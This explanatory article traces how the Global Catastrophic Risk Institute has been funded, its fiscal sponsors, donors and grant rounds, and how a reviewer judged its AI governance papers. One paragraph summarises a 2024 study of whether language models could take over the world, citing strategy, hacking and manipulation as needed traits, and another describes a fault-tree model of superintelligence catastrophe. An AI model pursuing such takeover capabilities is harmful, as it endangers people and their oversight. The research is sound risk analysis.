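# How the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has been funded, 2011 to 2026

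## What is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and what do tax returns show about its money?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that studies global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that could seriously harm or destroy human civilisation worldwide. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011, late in the year according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with many of the same dangers. GCRI says the two met at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. Baum, who studied optics and electrical engineering before taking a doctorate in geography, is still the executive director. Barrett was director of research until he took a job in the US government.

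GCRI is small but studies many subjects. The work that Baum (2026) lists on his website includes a model of the probability of nuclear war that draws on 60 historical incidents, surveys of projects to build human-level AI, studies of refuges for surviving a pandemic, and an analysis of whether using nuclear explosives against asteroids would create more risk than it removed. GCRI also works on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company rules and institutions that shape how AI is built and used, and research on them. A newer subject is the decline of democracy in the United States. GCRI appears to have no central office. Baum gives New York City as his home in *Bio*, and the only postal address on GCRI's donations page belongs to a different organisation, in Calabasas, California.

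### A project inside another charity

The organisation in Calabasas is Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), a charity that houses many small projects, and GCRI is legally one of them. Supporters who give to GCRI by cheque make it out to SEE and write GCRI's name in the memo line. They can deduct the gift because SEE, unlike GCRI, has its own tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code.

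This arrangement is called fiscal sponsorship. A registered charity, the fiscal sponsor, legally houses a smaller project, receives its donations and files the tax return that covers it, while the people running the project raise the money and do the work. Aspen Global Change Institute's *Sponsored Programs* describes the usual clients as worthwhile initiatives that lack the tax status and administrative capacity to accept charitable gifts. When GCRI explained the idea to its supporters, it mentioned projects too small to justify becoming stand-alone organisations. US-RSE (2023), an association of research software engineers, told its members that a sponsor would also let it sign contracts and hire employees without the expense of forming a nonprofit.

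GCRI's funding is hard to trace through tax returns. Most larger tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year, and the public can read it. The form shows total revenue and spending, assets and debts, a description of the main programmes, and the pay of directors, officers and some staff, but not who gave the money. In the public data from one return that covers GCRI, every field for a contributor's name, address and amount contains only the word "RESTRICTED".

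Searches by name have found no Form 990 that GCRI filed itself, and small size alone would not explain why. According to *Social And Environmental Entrepreneurs Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings, a charity with less than $50,000 in revenue need only send the IRS an electronic postcard, and one with less than $200,000 in revenue and $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form, the 990-EZ. GCRI's budget in 2018 was about $140,000, and an independent charity with that much income would have had to file at least the shorter form.

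GCRI's legal position explains the gap better. SEE offers two kinds of sponsorship, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs*. Under "Model A, Direct Project", the project is legally part of the sponsor, which employs its staff and owns its money. Under "Model C, Preapproved Grant Relationship", the project is a separate entity and the sponsor passes donations on to it as grants. GCRI calls itself "a project of" SEE, and SEE has reported Baum's pay among that of its own staff. Both facts point to Model A, under which GCRI would have nothing to file.

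### From Blue Marble Space to SEE

SEE is GCRI's second sponsor. The first was Blue Marble Space, a Seattle charity for space science and public education that Sanjoy Som founded in 2009. GCRI's connection to the charity came through Baum's friend Jacob Haqq-Misra, who helped to launch it. The two met as graduate students at Penn State and wrote several papers together on what the study of life in the universe implies for human civilisation. In an early interview with Haqq-Misra, Baum described Blue Marble Space as GCRI's "parent organization". The charity's research arm, the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science (BMSIS), welcomed GCRI as one of its divisions and as a "startup think tank".

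Blue Marble Space was so small that its tax return gives a better view of GCRI than any later return does. For the year from October 2012 to September 2013, ProPublica's *Blue Marble Space* shows revenue of $214,545 and expenses of $132,856. The charity reported 45 volunteers and no employees. The same IRS filing, which the website Siviq reproduces field by field, lists GCRI separately, with $33,872 in spending and $32,837 in revenue. GCRI therefore accounted for about a quarter of its sponsor's spending and spent about $1,000 more than it took in. GCRI's figures cover barely ten months because it left before the year ended.

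GCRI's line also contains $14,742 in "grants". That entry is meant for grants that the charity paid out, but Blue Marble Space seems to have entered grants that it received. For its research institute it entered $147,415, which is exactly its income from NASA that year and far more than the institute spent, and elsewhere on the form it reported paying no grants. If so, grants made up a little under half of GCRI's revenue. Blue Marble Space did not record which payer supported which project. Its sources of income that year included the Skoll Global Threats Fund ($8,658) and the geography department at Penn State ($3,800), where Baum had earned his doctorate. Either sum could have been for GCRI.

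In the explanatory notes to the same filing, Blue Marble Space stated that GCRI had legally separated from it as of 29 July 2013 and was now a project of SEE. GCRI confirmed the legal separation in its announcement of the move and expressed enthusiasm about the new sponsor. SEE's size, experience and services suggest a motive, though only by inference. SEE took in $6.1 million in 2013, nearly thirty times as much as Blue Marble Space, and had been sponsoring projects since 1994. Its directory entry lists payroll, insurance, legal services, bookkeeping and a retirement plan, which would have been more useful to a think tank that hoped to employ people than a partner in astrobiology would.

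GCRI had been gone from Blue Marble Space for two years by the year to September 2015, so the mere $3,212 in contributions that the charity reported for that year doesn't show a collapse in donations to GCRI. That year's filing, as reproduced in Siviq's *Blue Marble Space*, lists the charity's programmes as its research institute, a network for astrobiologists, sales of a "Blue Marble" flag and a venture growing produce in Pennsylvania. The charity itself wasn't collapsing either, since it earned another $302,600 from services, most of it from NASA.

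### What SEE's returns reveal

After the move, the tax record shows almost nothing about GCRI, because the figures ProPublica extracts from SEE's returns are totals for all of SEE's projects. GCRI's budget of about $140,000 was roughly 0.7% of SEE's $19,226,009 in expenses in 2018, so GCRI could have doubled in size or closed that year without visibly changing the totals. Its share has probably shrunk since, because SEE's expenses reached $82.0 million in 2024, and a budget of $140,000 would be less than 0.2% of that.

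Baum's pay is the only item in the extracted data from SEE's returns that belongs to GCRI alone. SEE listed him as a project director who received $104,336 in 2019 and $101,710 in 2020. It also reported "other" compensation, which usually means benefits such as health insurance and retirement contributions, of $6,737 in 2019 and $8,716 in 2020. His total compensation was therefore $111,073 in 2019 and $110,426 in 2020.

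Baum appears in the pay tables only for 2019 and 2020, but his absence from the others is poor evidence of a pay cut. A charity must list all its directors, officers and key employees, but of its remaining staff it lists only the five best paid, and only those who received more than $100,000. Baum exceeded that threshold by a few thousand dollars in 2019 and by less than two thousand in 2020, and in both years he was the lowest-paid project director in the table. SEE then grew very quickly, and better-paid people took the five places.

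| Year | SEE's total expenses | Lowest pay of any project director in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $19,226,009 | No project directors listed |
| 2019 | $18,530,653 | $104,336 (Baum) |
| 2020 | $20,480,142 | $101,710 (Baum) |
| 2021 | $35,293,558 | $149,499 |
| 2022 | $59,400,322 | $187,792 |
| 2023 | $78,030,066 | $210,385 |
| 2024 | $82,017,260 | $212,308 |

So from 2021 onwards, Baum could have had a pay rise of more than 40% and still not appeared in the table. His absence before 2019 is also no evidence of what he earned. SEE paid $5.5 million in wages in 2018 but named only its unpaid board members that year, as it had in every pay table since 2014. Perhaps nobody else passed the $100,000 threshold, or perhaps SEE changed how it filled in the form.

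SEE also charges a fee, which its entry in the Fiscal Sponsor Directory gives as 6.5% of every donation. On $140,000 that would be $9,100 a year. The rate looks low for a fiscal sponsor. US-RSE's sponsor takes 10% of gross revenue and 15% of government funds, which US-RSE considered in line with most other sponsors, and BMSIS puts the overhead rate at Blue Marble Space at 15%. The rates GCRI itself pays SEE and paid its first sponsor are unconfirmed. Sponsors can agree different terms with different projects, and the directory entry, which is undated, may be out of date. It names as managing director a man whom SEE listed under that title in 2021 but as chief operating officer from 2022.

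Alongside the most recent return, ProPublica reports that an independent audit of SEE for 2024 identified "material noncompliance", which means a failure to follow requirements in law, regulations, contracts or grant agreements. The auditors also found a "significant deficiency" in internal controls, a weakness that could limit SEE's ability to track and report its finances reliably. This is a serious finding, though one step below the worst grade, a "material weakness". Charities must submit such audits when they spend $750,000 or more of federal grant money in a year, and ProPublica's summary doesn't link either problem to a particular project. The findings concern SEE and are not evidence of wrongdoing or poor bookkeeping at GCRI, but a donor to GCRI still has some reason to care about them, because SEE receives the donation and keeps the accounts.

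## Who has paid for GCRI, and how much has it asked for?

Nearly all the gifts to GCRI whose size is public came from Gordon Irlam, an individual donor, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants on long-term risks. Neither appears in the record before late 2018. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for most of the grants that SFF recommends.

The figures below come mainly from GCRI's reports and appeals and from its funders' announcements. GCRI published an approximate budget for each year from 2018 to 2021 but not its total income. Dashes mark missing figures.

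| Period | Budget or spending | Amount sought | Gifts and grants of known size | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to September 2012 | – | – | – | – |
| October 2012 to July 2013 | $33,872 | – | $14,742 (probably grants) | – |
| August 2013 to 2017 | $100,000 to $150,000 a year in the later years | – | – | – |
| 2018 | About $140,000 | $1.5 million over three years | $250,000 | Irlam |
| 2019 | About $250,000 | Up to $1.5 million | $90,000 | SFF |
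| 2020 | About $300,000 | No sum named | $349,000 | SFF and Tallinn |
| 2021 | About $400,000 | No sum named | $448,000 | Irlam ($400,000) and Tallinn ($48,000) |

Irlam also gave money for work in 2020, but the amount is missing from the public record. Half of the $400,000 he gave in 2021 was for work in 2022.

### The early years

GCRI began with very little money. Blue Marble Space had no employees in the year to September 2013, so anyone who worked on GCRI then was a volunteer, a contractor or employed by someone else.

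The field was small at the time, and GCRI was small even by its standards. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a brief survey by a large American grantmaker, lists seven organisations that worked on such risks in general, including GCRI. Open Philanthropy thought the field's budgets totalled a few million dollars a year. The two largest organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had budgets of about $1.1 million a year each. GCRI spent $33,872 over roughly ten months, about 3% of either organisation's annual budget.

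GCRI reported in 2018 that it had worked for several years on $100,000 to $150,000 a year and had spent all its funds each year. The money paid Baum to work full time and other people to work some hours, mainly Barrett and Robert de Neufville, a political scientist. Both men earned most of their income from jobs unrelated to global catastrophic risk. Baum also took occasional outside work, and often accepted pay well below the market rate to keep GCRI running.

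Little evidence survives of who paid for GCRI. It said it had received some money from the US Department of Homeland Security, through a limited grant programme that had since closed, but did not give the amount or date. It also said that it had raised more in recent years by emphasising AI and nuclear weapons. Some of the AI money may have come from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round of AI safety grants, but a grant to Baum from that round is unconfirmed.

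### The 2018 plan

At the end of 2018, GCRI asked for $1.5 million over three years, or about $500,000 a year. According to its *2018 Annual Report* (2018), it had never raised more than around $200,000.

The plan was to employ Baum, Barrett and de Neufville full time for three years, with a modest sum left over for further hires and contract work. In GCRI's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates*, Baum wrote that GCRI had about 1.5 full-time workers in 2018 on a budget of about $140,000, which he called "an unusually cost-effective operation". That is about $93,000 per full-time worker, including all overheads, compared with as much as $167,000 under the plan. GCRI was therefore asking for twice as much labour and, most likely, for salaries closer to the market rate.

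GCRI based its case for growth on its position between academic research and practical decisions. It argued that it understood the whole range of risks, knew people across the field and could move between research and outreach as opportunities arose. Because it had no central office, it could hire senior people who didn't want to move. It also pointed to its low overheads, with SEE charging it 6.5%.

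Some of the promised benefits would have gone to other organisations. GCRI expected to meet and mentor many potential recruits as it expanded, and to refer some of them elsewhere. It also hoped to advise donors about where else to give. Donors sometimes asked for such advice already, but GCRI had a conflict of interest while it needed their money itself.

The case was weaker on what a donor would get. GCRI set out plans on seven topics, from nuclear war to nanotechnology, and acknowledged that it probably couldn't do all the work in 2019. Its choice of topics would depend largely on what donors would fund. That flexibility was sensible for a small think tank with unpredictable income, but the plans included no estimate of how much more GCRI could achieve with a gift of several hundred thousand dollars.

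Baum gave several reasons why GCRI had stayed small. Donors tend to make large grants to organisations that are already large, so small ones struggle to grow. Few funders supported work on global catastrophic risk, and government programmes such as those of the National Science Foundation preferred risks that seemed more probable and less speculative. The dedicated funders almost always paid for work on a single risk, whereas GCRI specialised in questions involving several. Baum also admitted that he had "not always been the most capable fundraiser". The annual report repeats all of these reasons except the last.

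Open Philanthropy's approach at least partly fits the complaint about single-risk funding. In its 2014 survey, it had no strong view on whether work on particular risks or across risks would do more good, but it felt it understood philanthropy on individual risks somewhat better. It later set up separate programmes for pandemics and advanced AI, although it also has one for building up the field as a whole.

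Open Philanthropy knew of GCRI. The survey drew mainly on conversations with two people, including Baum, and the charity evaluator GiveWell published notes of his interview as *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013). Yet GCRI mentioned no grant from Open Philanthropy in its annual reports from 2018 to 2021. A large grant in those years is therefore unlikely, but GCRI didn't name all its donors, and the lack of a mention in these reports isn't evidence about earlier years.

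Baum posted the appeal on 18 December 2018 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, whose members include many donors interested in these risks. He asked for ideas and criticism as well as money, but nobody commented. The forum's topic page, EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, shows 11 points for the post, a score based on readers' votes. GCRI's offer of free career advice there five months later got 26 points and three comments. The lack of comments on the appeal suggests that the plan drew little public interest, but Baum had also invited private replies, so it may still have reached donors.

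### Gordon Irlam's gift

By the time Baum posted on the forum, GCRI already had a sixth of the money. It had announced a $250,000 gift from Irlam for research and outreach on AI. The gift would mainly pay Baum and de Neufville during 2019.

Irlam's reasons closely matched GCRI's own case. He thought GCRI did solid work on a very small budget and was "one of the only US organizations working on these issues". He hoped it could expand its research and outreach enough to influence how companies and society responded to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

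The gift covered six projects. Four dealt with how companies govern AI, the risks of military involvement in AI, cooperation between rival developers, and whether AI ethics favours humans too heavily. A fifth applied general risk-governance lessons to AI, and the sixth would train and mentor people entering the field. Except for the mentoring and some of the governance work, the money was for a single risk, AI. GCRI had just described this type of funding as a problem for an organisation like itself.

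GCRI did bring de Neufville on full time. Its next priority was to bring Barrett on full time too, and perhaps to hire one other senior person, whom Baum said he could discuss only in private.

### Growth without the full sum

In 2019 GCRI's budget rose to about $250,000, roughly the size of Irlam's gift. Money was still tight, and in May de Neufville told people who wanted to work with GCRI that it couldn't pay them, though he hoped this would change. GCRI advised more than 50 people that year through a new programme whose main expense was a $150 subscription to an internet phone service.

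GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) thanks Irlam, SFF and "many other generous donors", and reports enough reserves to last until the beginning of 2021. GCRI again sought up to $1.5 million, without subtracting what it had already raised.

Irlam's preference for AI also affected what GCRI worked on. It had planned to cover seven topics in 2019, but most of its funding was for AI, and it did no work on nanotechnology or the aftermath of a catastrophe.

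GCRI (2020) asked for money to expand and to keep operating for longer, but it dropped the $1.5 million target and named no new sum. It planned to grow cautiously in case the COVID-19 pandemic reduced donations. Even so, its budget had risen to about $300,000, which paid for a new project manager and research assistant, McKenna Fitzgerald. GCRI could also now pay some outside collaborators for temporary or part-time work, which it could not do in May 2019.

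In 2021 GCRI's budget reached about $400,000, and it hired Andrea Owe, an ethicist, as a research associate. Baum (2021), in *February Newsletter*, reported a new gift of $200,000 from Irlam for that year's work on AI. Irlam argued that a technical method for making AGI safe would be useless unless somebody used it, and he saw getting it used as a question of policy. Fitzgerald (2021), in *December Newsletter*, announced another $200,000 from Irlam for 2022.

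GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) again names no target. It states that GCRI had enough reserves to operate until the beginning of 2023. GCRI had thus ended three years in a row with slightly more than a year of runway, the time it could operate on money it already held. This was an improvement on the years when it had spent everything, but each increase in income had gone into a larger budget, so the runway had not lengthened.

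GCRI also grew differently from how it had planned. None of these annual reports records Barrett joining full time. Irlam's money paid for Barrett to begin advising the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on AI risk in early 2021, but he continued that work with other funding and through posts at two organisations in Berkeley. Meanwhile, GCRI had added Fitzgerald and Owe, in positions more junior than those of the three leaders the 2018 plan would have supported.

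### How SFF decides, and what it gave

SFF uses a method it calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". In each round, five or six people called recommenders study the applications. Each specifies how valuable more money would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. An applicant's first $50,000, for example, might seem much more useful than its next $50,000. The recommenders discuss and revise their judgements.

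Tallinn and the other funders similarly specify how much they value following each recommender's advice. SFF combines these inputs by simulating many ways of dividing the money among the recommenders, and the funders can then adjust the results. SFF explained in its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) that the system tends to favour an applicant that at least one recommender is excited about over one that they all mildly like.

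| Round | Recommended for GCRI | Payer | All grants listed in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2019 | $60,000 | – | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | $30,000 | SFF | $2.0 million |
| First half of 2020 | $140,000 | – | – |
| Second half of 2020 | $209,000 | Tallinn | $3.6 million |
| First half of 2021 | $48,000 | Tallinn | $9.8 million |
| Second half of 2021 | Not listed | – | $9.6 million |
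| First half of 2022 | $15,000 | Tallinn | $8.7 million |

The EA Forum's topic page puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) support at "nearly $450,000" by June 2022. The five rounds it cites add up to $442,000, but it omits the third quarter of 2019, which brings the total to $502,000. These figures are for recommended grants, and SFF warns that some may fall through for practical reasons. GCRI did receive the largest grant, the $209,000 recommended in *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), and announced it early in 2021.

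SFF's grants were more flexible than Irlam's but much less predictable. SFF labelled them "general support", so GCRI could spend them on salaries, administration or any of its seven topics. GCRI's share of the money fell from 5.8% in the second half of 2020 to 0.5% in the next round, when the total was nearly three times as large. GCRI does not appear in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), either because it didn't apply or because it didn't succeed. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) then listed $15,000 for GCRI, less than 0.2% of the round.

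The S-Process may explain some of this. If one enthusiastic recommender can secure a large grant, an applicant's funding can change when that person leaves the panel. The recommenders SFF named changed a good deal between rounds, apart from Oliver Habryka, who took part in at least four, and several others stayed anonymous. SFF hasn't published the recommenders' opinions of GCRI, so this is a guess.

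GCRI's small size is a less convincing explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1 million for one academic's research group at Cambridge and $898,000 to support a single researcher at Berkeley, in the same round in which GCRI received $48,000. Being a project of SEE was not a disadvantage either. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which SEE also housed in 2019, received $140,000 in that year's last round, when GCRI received $30,000. Other donors may well have preferred large organisations, as Baum believed, but SFF was willing to give large sums to very small ones.

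### How close GCRI came, and who made the difference

GCRI fell well short of its 2018 plan, measured by spending. Its budgets for 2019, 2020 and 2021 add up to about $950,000, or 63% of the $1.5 million in the plan.

GCRI came closer to its target in the amount it raised. The gifts of known size from late 2018 to the end of 2021 total $1,137,000, or 76% of the target, though $200,000 of that was for 2022. GCRI probably raised more than this. It had been using up its funds every year before Irlam's first gift, and at the end of 2021 it had enough for about another year, or roughly $400,000. To spend $950,000 and still have that much left, it would have needed to raise about $1.35 million. This estimate is rough because GCRI rounded its budgets and reported only how long its reserves would last.

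GCRI may have raised about 90% of what it had asked for, but the money arrived one year at a time, and Irlam restricted his share to AI. The plan depended on having three years of salaries secured, so that experienced people could leave other jobs.

Irlam's gifts of known size total $650,000 over this period, and the grants through SFF total $487,000. Together they make up about 84% of the estimated $1.35 million. If the missing gift for 2020 was also around $200,000, the two sources supplied almost all of it.

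That left GCRI at serious risk of a budget shortfall if either source gave less. Irlam's $200,000 for 2022 would cover only half of a $400,000 budget, and the three SFF rounds from the start of 2021 to mid-2022 brought GCRI $63,000 in total.

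## What AI governance work did the money buy, and how did Larks judge it?

GCRI's work on AI was mostly papers, with some policy outreach. A writer who posts on the EA Forum as Larks reviewed many of the papers in yearly comparisons of AI safety charities from 2016 to 2021. Larks liked how much GCRI produced on very little money and donated to it, but became less impressed once its budget grew.

### GCRI's main work on AI

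Two of the papers survey projects to build AGI. In 2017 Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Baum and a colleague repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries, though some of the increase may be due to a better search. For-profit projects claimed ethical or humanitarian aims more often than academic ones did. The surveys relied on public information, so these claims are weak evidence of how the projects behave.

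Barrett and Baum also modelled how a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans, could cause a catastrophe. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to show which combinations of failures would lead to an accident. Theirs covered both the AI and the people developing and managing it, and marked points where someone could intervene. Other analysts could add probabilities to the model to estimate the risk.

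In 2018 Baum published two papers on public argument about superintelligence. In one he warned that companies and researchers might encourage doubt about the risk to avoid regulation or protect their funding, and in the other he discussed how to counter misinformation. GCRI also did outreach to the US Congress on AI that year.

GCRI later published papers on the subjects of at least four of the six projects in Irlam's first gift:

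- **Lessons from other risks.** A 2019 paper by Baum, de Neufville, Barrett and a colleague compared AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. It looked at how experts reached a consensus on each risk and how people dealt with vested interests.
- **Companies.** A 2021 paper by Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Baum examined how managers, workers, investors, governments and others could steer a company's AI work towards the public interest.
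- **Cooperation between rivals.** De Neufville and Baum reviewed research on collective action in 2021. Each developer may gain by moving fast even if all of them would be safer moving slowly. The remedies they considered were regulation, markets and self-organisation by the people involved.
- **Nonhumans.** Owe and Baum found in 2021 that few statements of AI principles explicitly mention animals. They argued that nonhumans deserve some moral weight, even if less than humans.

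Another 2021 paper, led by Cihon, was about AI certification. Buyers usually can't see how a developer built an AI system, but a certificate could show them whether the developer followed ethical principles. Cihon and the coauthors recommended criteria that would stay useful as the technology changed, such as ethics training for developers.

GCRI's money paid for only some of the work associated with its people. Irlam's money covered only the start of Barrett's advice to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Baum was lead author of a 2018 paper on the long-term future of civilisation, but several of his 13 co-authors worked at other institutes. Larks also credited GCRI with David Denkenberger's research on feeding people after a disaster, a subject that later had its own organisation, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters.

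In 2024 Baum assessed whether large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could take over the world and kill everyone. He compared existing models with the characteristics that earlier theorists thought an AI would need for a takeover, such as skill at strategy, hacking and manipulating people, and found that the models fell well short. He thought later models might too, because of limits in the underlying method, but he saw some risk because experts disagreed about those limits and the models had already surprised people. He recommended watching for warning signs and taking more aggressive measures only if they appeared. His verdict was about models of the GPT-4 generation and can't be used to judge the much more capable models of 2026.

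### How Larks compared charities

Larks, who worked in investment, compared the role to that of a securities analyst. Each year Larks read papers from every organisation, judged their value and weighed that value against the organisation's budget. The judgement was subjective, and Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". Larks ended each comparison with personal donation decisions written in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

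This method put GCRI at a disadvantage in two ways. Larks mainly considered AI, and mentioned papers on nuclear war or asteroids without claiming the expertise to judge them. Most of GCRI's AI papers were also about strategy, and by 2018 Larks valued new strategy papers less than before because few of them changed Larks' views.

Larks gave policy outreach little credit, finding it hard to tell who was responsible for growing interest in AI safety and doubting that lobbying would help. Larks thought governments would pass no useful policy until leading AI researchers agreed it was needed, and that pushing for regulation too early could turn those researchers against safety. Larks judged outreach to the general public more harshly, as "probably negative in expectation".

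The objection to lobbying is reasonable, but it is a prediction about politics, and a donor who disagreed would have valued GCRI more highly. GCRI's work with Congress and Barrett's advice to a standards agency were attempts to influence policy directly. Larks' 2018 assessment of GCRI doesn't mention the Congress work.

### Praise for a cheap think tank

In 2016 Larks praised Barrett and Baum's "very methodical" model and a paper by Baum on how to promote safe AI. Baum argued that the military and the car industry might help to create a culture of safety, and that talk of an "AI arms race" would make it harder to build one. Larks said the paper had significantly changed their own thinking, and doubted that anyone in the AI industry would have written either work. Baum had told Larks that one of GCRI's main strengths was dealing with people who had a stake in these risks. Larks agreed that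 this mattered but found it hard to evaluate from outside.

GCRI spent $98,000 in 2015 and about $170,000 in 2016, roughly a tenth of what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent. Larks decided to donate mostly to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and to give a smaller sum to GCRI.

GCRI's spending fell to about $117,000 in 2017, apparently because its grants from the Department of Homeland Security had ended. If so, the grants ended around 2016 or 2017. Larks called the budget "shockingly low considering their productivity" and made "significant" donations to MIRI and GCRI.

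Larks praised the 2017 survey of AGI projects as huge and informative, but wanted it to distinguish better between a leader such as DeepMind and much smaller efforts. Another paper by Baum argued that building an AI to learn its ethics from people would still leave its programmers with a lot of power, because they would have to choose whose values to include and how to measure and combine them. Larks wasn't fully convinced, since averaging many people's views might cancel out their errors, but liked the discussion of whose values should count. Larks was less persuaded by Baum's proposal that people worried about near-term AI problems should work with people worried about long-term ones, and didn't see why either group would agree to it.

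In comments on these posts, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, twice urged readers to support GCRI. He had found Baum and Denkenberger generous with information and contacts, and thought GCRI had never had enough money to show what it could do. His support is somewhat more credible because CSER was competing for the same donors. He thought the case for supporting GCRI was stronger for global catastrophic risk as a whole than for AI safety alone.

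Larks discussed nine GCRI publications in 2018. The most favourable comment was about the paper on civilisation's long-term future, which Larks thought could become the standard reference on its subject. There were more objections to the three papers on AI:

- **Scepticism as a political tool.** Larks found the risk plausible but wanted Baum to compare it with the opposite one, that companies might gain control of their regulators. Nearly all the bad actors in Baum's examples in both misinformation papers were right-wing, which Larks thought made the discussion somewhat partisan.
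- **Countering misinformation.** Larks thought the advice on correcting false beliefs was mostly sophisticated, but doubted that pressure from the public or the state would do much for AI safety.
- **Disagreement between experts.** Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy broke down a dispute about AI risk between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. They expressed each man's views as probabilities, then added their own estimate of who was right. Larks objected that this last step simply returned the authors' own opinion.

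To illustrate the problem with the last of these papers, suppose one expert puts a risk at 80% and another puts it at 10%. An author who thinks each is equally likely to be right gets 45%, but one who is 90% confident in the first expert gets 73%. The experts' estimates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much the author trusts each expert. Larks was right about the final figure, though breaking down the dispute can still show which disagreements matter most.

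Larks gave to GCRI again in 2018, mainly because it compared well with CSER. Both covered many risks and mostly produced strategy papers. Larks wasn't sure that GCRI had produced less overall, even though CSER's budget of around $1 million was about seven times GCRI's. Ó hÉigeartaigh's reply weakened the comparison by listing 14 further CSER publications that he said Larks had not covered. Many were on other risks or had lead authors from outside CSER, but GCRI's total also included both kinds of work.

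Larks disclosed that GCRI had also shared information in confidence that may have affected the overall conclusion, so readers couldn't fully check the reasoning. Larks had friends at many of the other organisations but not at GCRI, so friendship probably doesn't explain the praise.

### Seven months of money, or two years

Larks estimated each charity's runway to see how urgently it needed donations. The 2018 formula was:

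runway in years = (cash + grants) ÷ (next year's budget − funding already committed for that year)

GCRI had about $280,000, including the $250,000 it had just received from Irlam. It hoped to spend about $500,000 a year, and Larks mentioned no other committed funding. At that rate, its money would have lasted about seven months. At its existing budget of $140,000 a year, it would have lasted two years.

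The formula therefore made GCRI look short of money partly because GCRI wanted to grow. A charity could make its need for money look more urgent by announcing a bigger plan. GCRI actually spent about $250,000 in 2019, and at that rate $280,000 would have lasted just over 13 months.

Larks saw the difficulty and gave no single figure for GCRI. Larks also wondered whether it was fair to count Irlam's gift, since some other charities had reported their finances earlier in the giving season. Without the gift, GCRI had only about $30,000, less than three months' spending at the old rate. Larks concluded that GCRI was probably shorter of funds than most of the other charities but was "not about to disband", because its part-time staff made its costs flexible.

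Larks initially thought a year's reserves gave a charity plenty of time to raise more. A reader objected that a charity with one annual fundraising drive would then come close to bankruptcy every year, and Larks agreed that 18 months might be more reasonable. At the end of 2019, GCRI had about $310,000 in reserves against a planned budget of $250,000, which was enough for more than a year but less than 18 months.

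### Fewer papers for more money

Larks's main worry about GCRI's plan to grow was that small organisations often seem to become less productive as they expand, perhaps because their early success depends on unusually productive founders. This was a real possibility at GCRI, where Baum had done most of the work in 2018. But GCRI planned to expand by employing its part-time researchers full time, which Larks considered much less risky than hiring new people.

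In 2019 GCRI took on a second full-time worker, but Larks found fewer papers to review. GCRI attributed this partly to timing, with some work due out soon, and partly to a greater emphasis on quality. Larks donated again in case the timing was just unlucky, but wanted to see more the following year.

The donor Adam Gleave had asked for the change in emphasis. He had won a 2017 lottery for the right to allocate a pool of donors' money, given some of it to GCRI, and advised it to produce less but better work. Larks had thought the advice plausible. GCRI then published less and looked worse in a comparison based largely on how much it produced for its budget.

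The table divides GCRI's spending by the number of its publications that Larks discussed in four of the comparisons. Larks didn't calculate these figures.

| Year | GCRI's spending | Publications discussed | Of which mainly on AI | Spending per publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $117,000 | 6 | 3 | $19,500 |
| 2018 | $140,000 | 9 | 3 | $15,600 |
| 2019 | $250,000 | 3 | 1 | $83,300 |
| 2021 | $415,000 | 6 | 5 | $69,200 |

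The figures are too crude to show that GCRI became less efficient after Irlam's first gift, as Larks had feared, although at first sight they suggest a roughly four- to fivefold drop. For 2018, the result depends heavily on what counts as a paper. Leaving out two working papers on nuclear war and a brief introduction to resilience would reduce the total to six, at about $23,000 each. Counting only the three papers on AI would raise the cost to about $47,000 each. Either way, the calculation divides all the spending among papers, ignoring both the cost and any results of the outreach to Congress.

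The early papers were also cheap partly because GCRI's people accepted low pay and earned money from outside jobs. Some of the later increase in cost therefore reflects GCRI paying a larger share of what its work really cost.

Papers also appear long after the money that pays for them. Three of the four papers listed above under Irlam's first gift came out in 2021, although the money was mainly for 2019. The 2019 count also leaves out GCRI's advising programme.

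The 2021 count includes a statement condemning that January's attack on the US Capitol but not the papers on corporate governance and certification. Larks grouped papers by the organisation of their first author, which may explain why neither is discussed under GCRI. Adding both would reduce the cost per publication that year to about $52,000. That is still well above the 2018 figure, so GCRI's output per dollar probably did fall as it grew, but by much less than the table suggests.

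The fall in volume mattered because volume was the main reason Larks had supported GCRI. From 2018 onwards, Larks called favourite papers "an excellent paper", but none of GCRI's papers in the 2018, 2019 or 2021 comparisons received that label. In 2021 Larks described most of GCRI's papers in a sentence or two, with little praise or criticism, but noted that the new survey of AGI projects had no obvious equivalent apart from GCRI's earlier survey.

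GCRI's finances, however, looked healthier than before. Larks reported that it had about $600,000 in cash and pledges at the end of 2021, enough for 1.7 years at its planned 2022 budget of $350,000. GCRI's own annual report implied reserves of about $400,000. The difference may be Irlam's $200,000 pledge for 2022, if Larks counted it and GCRI did not. If Larks' figure is right, GCRI had raised or been promised about $1.5 million since late 2018, roughly the amount it had originally sought.

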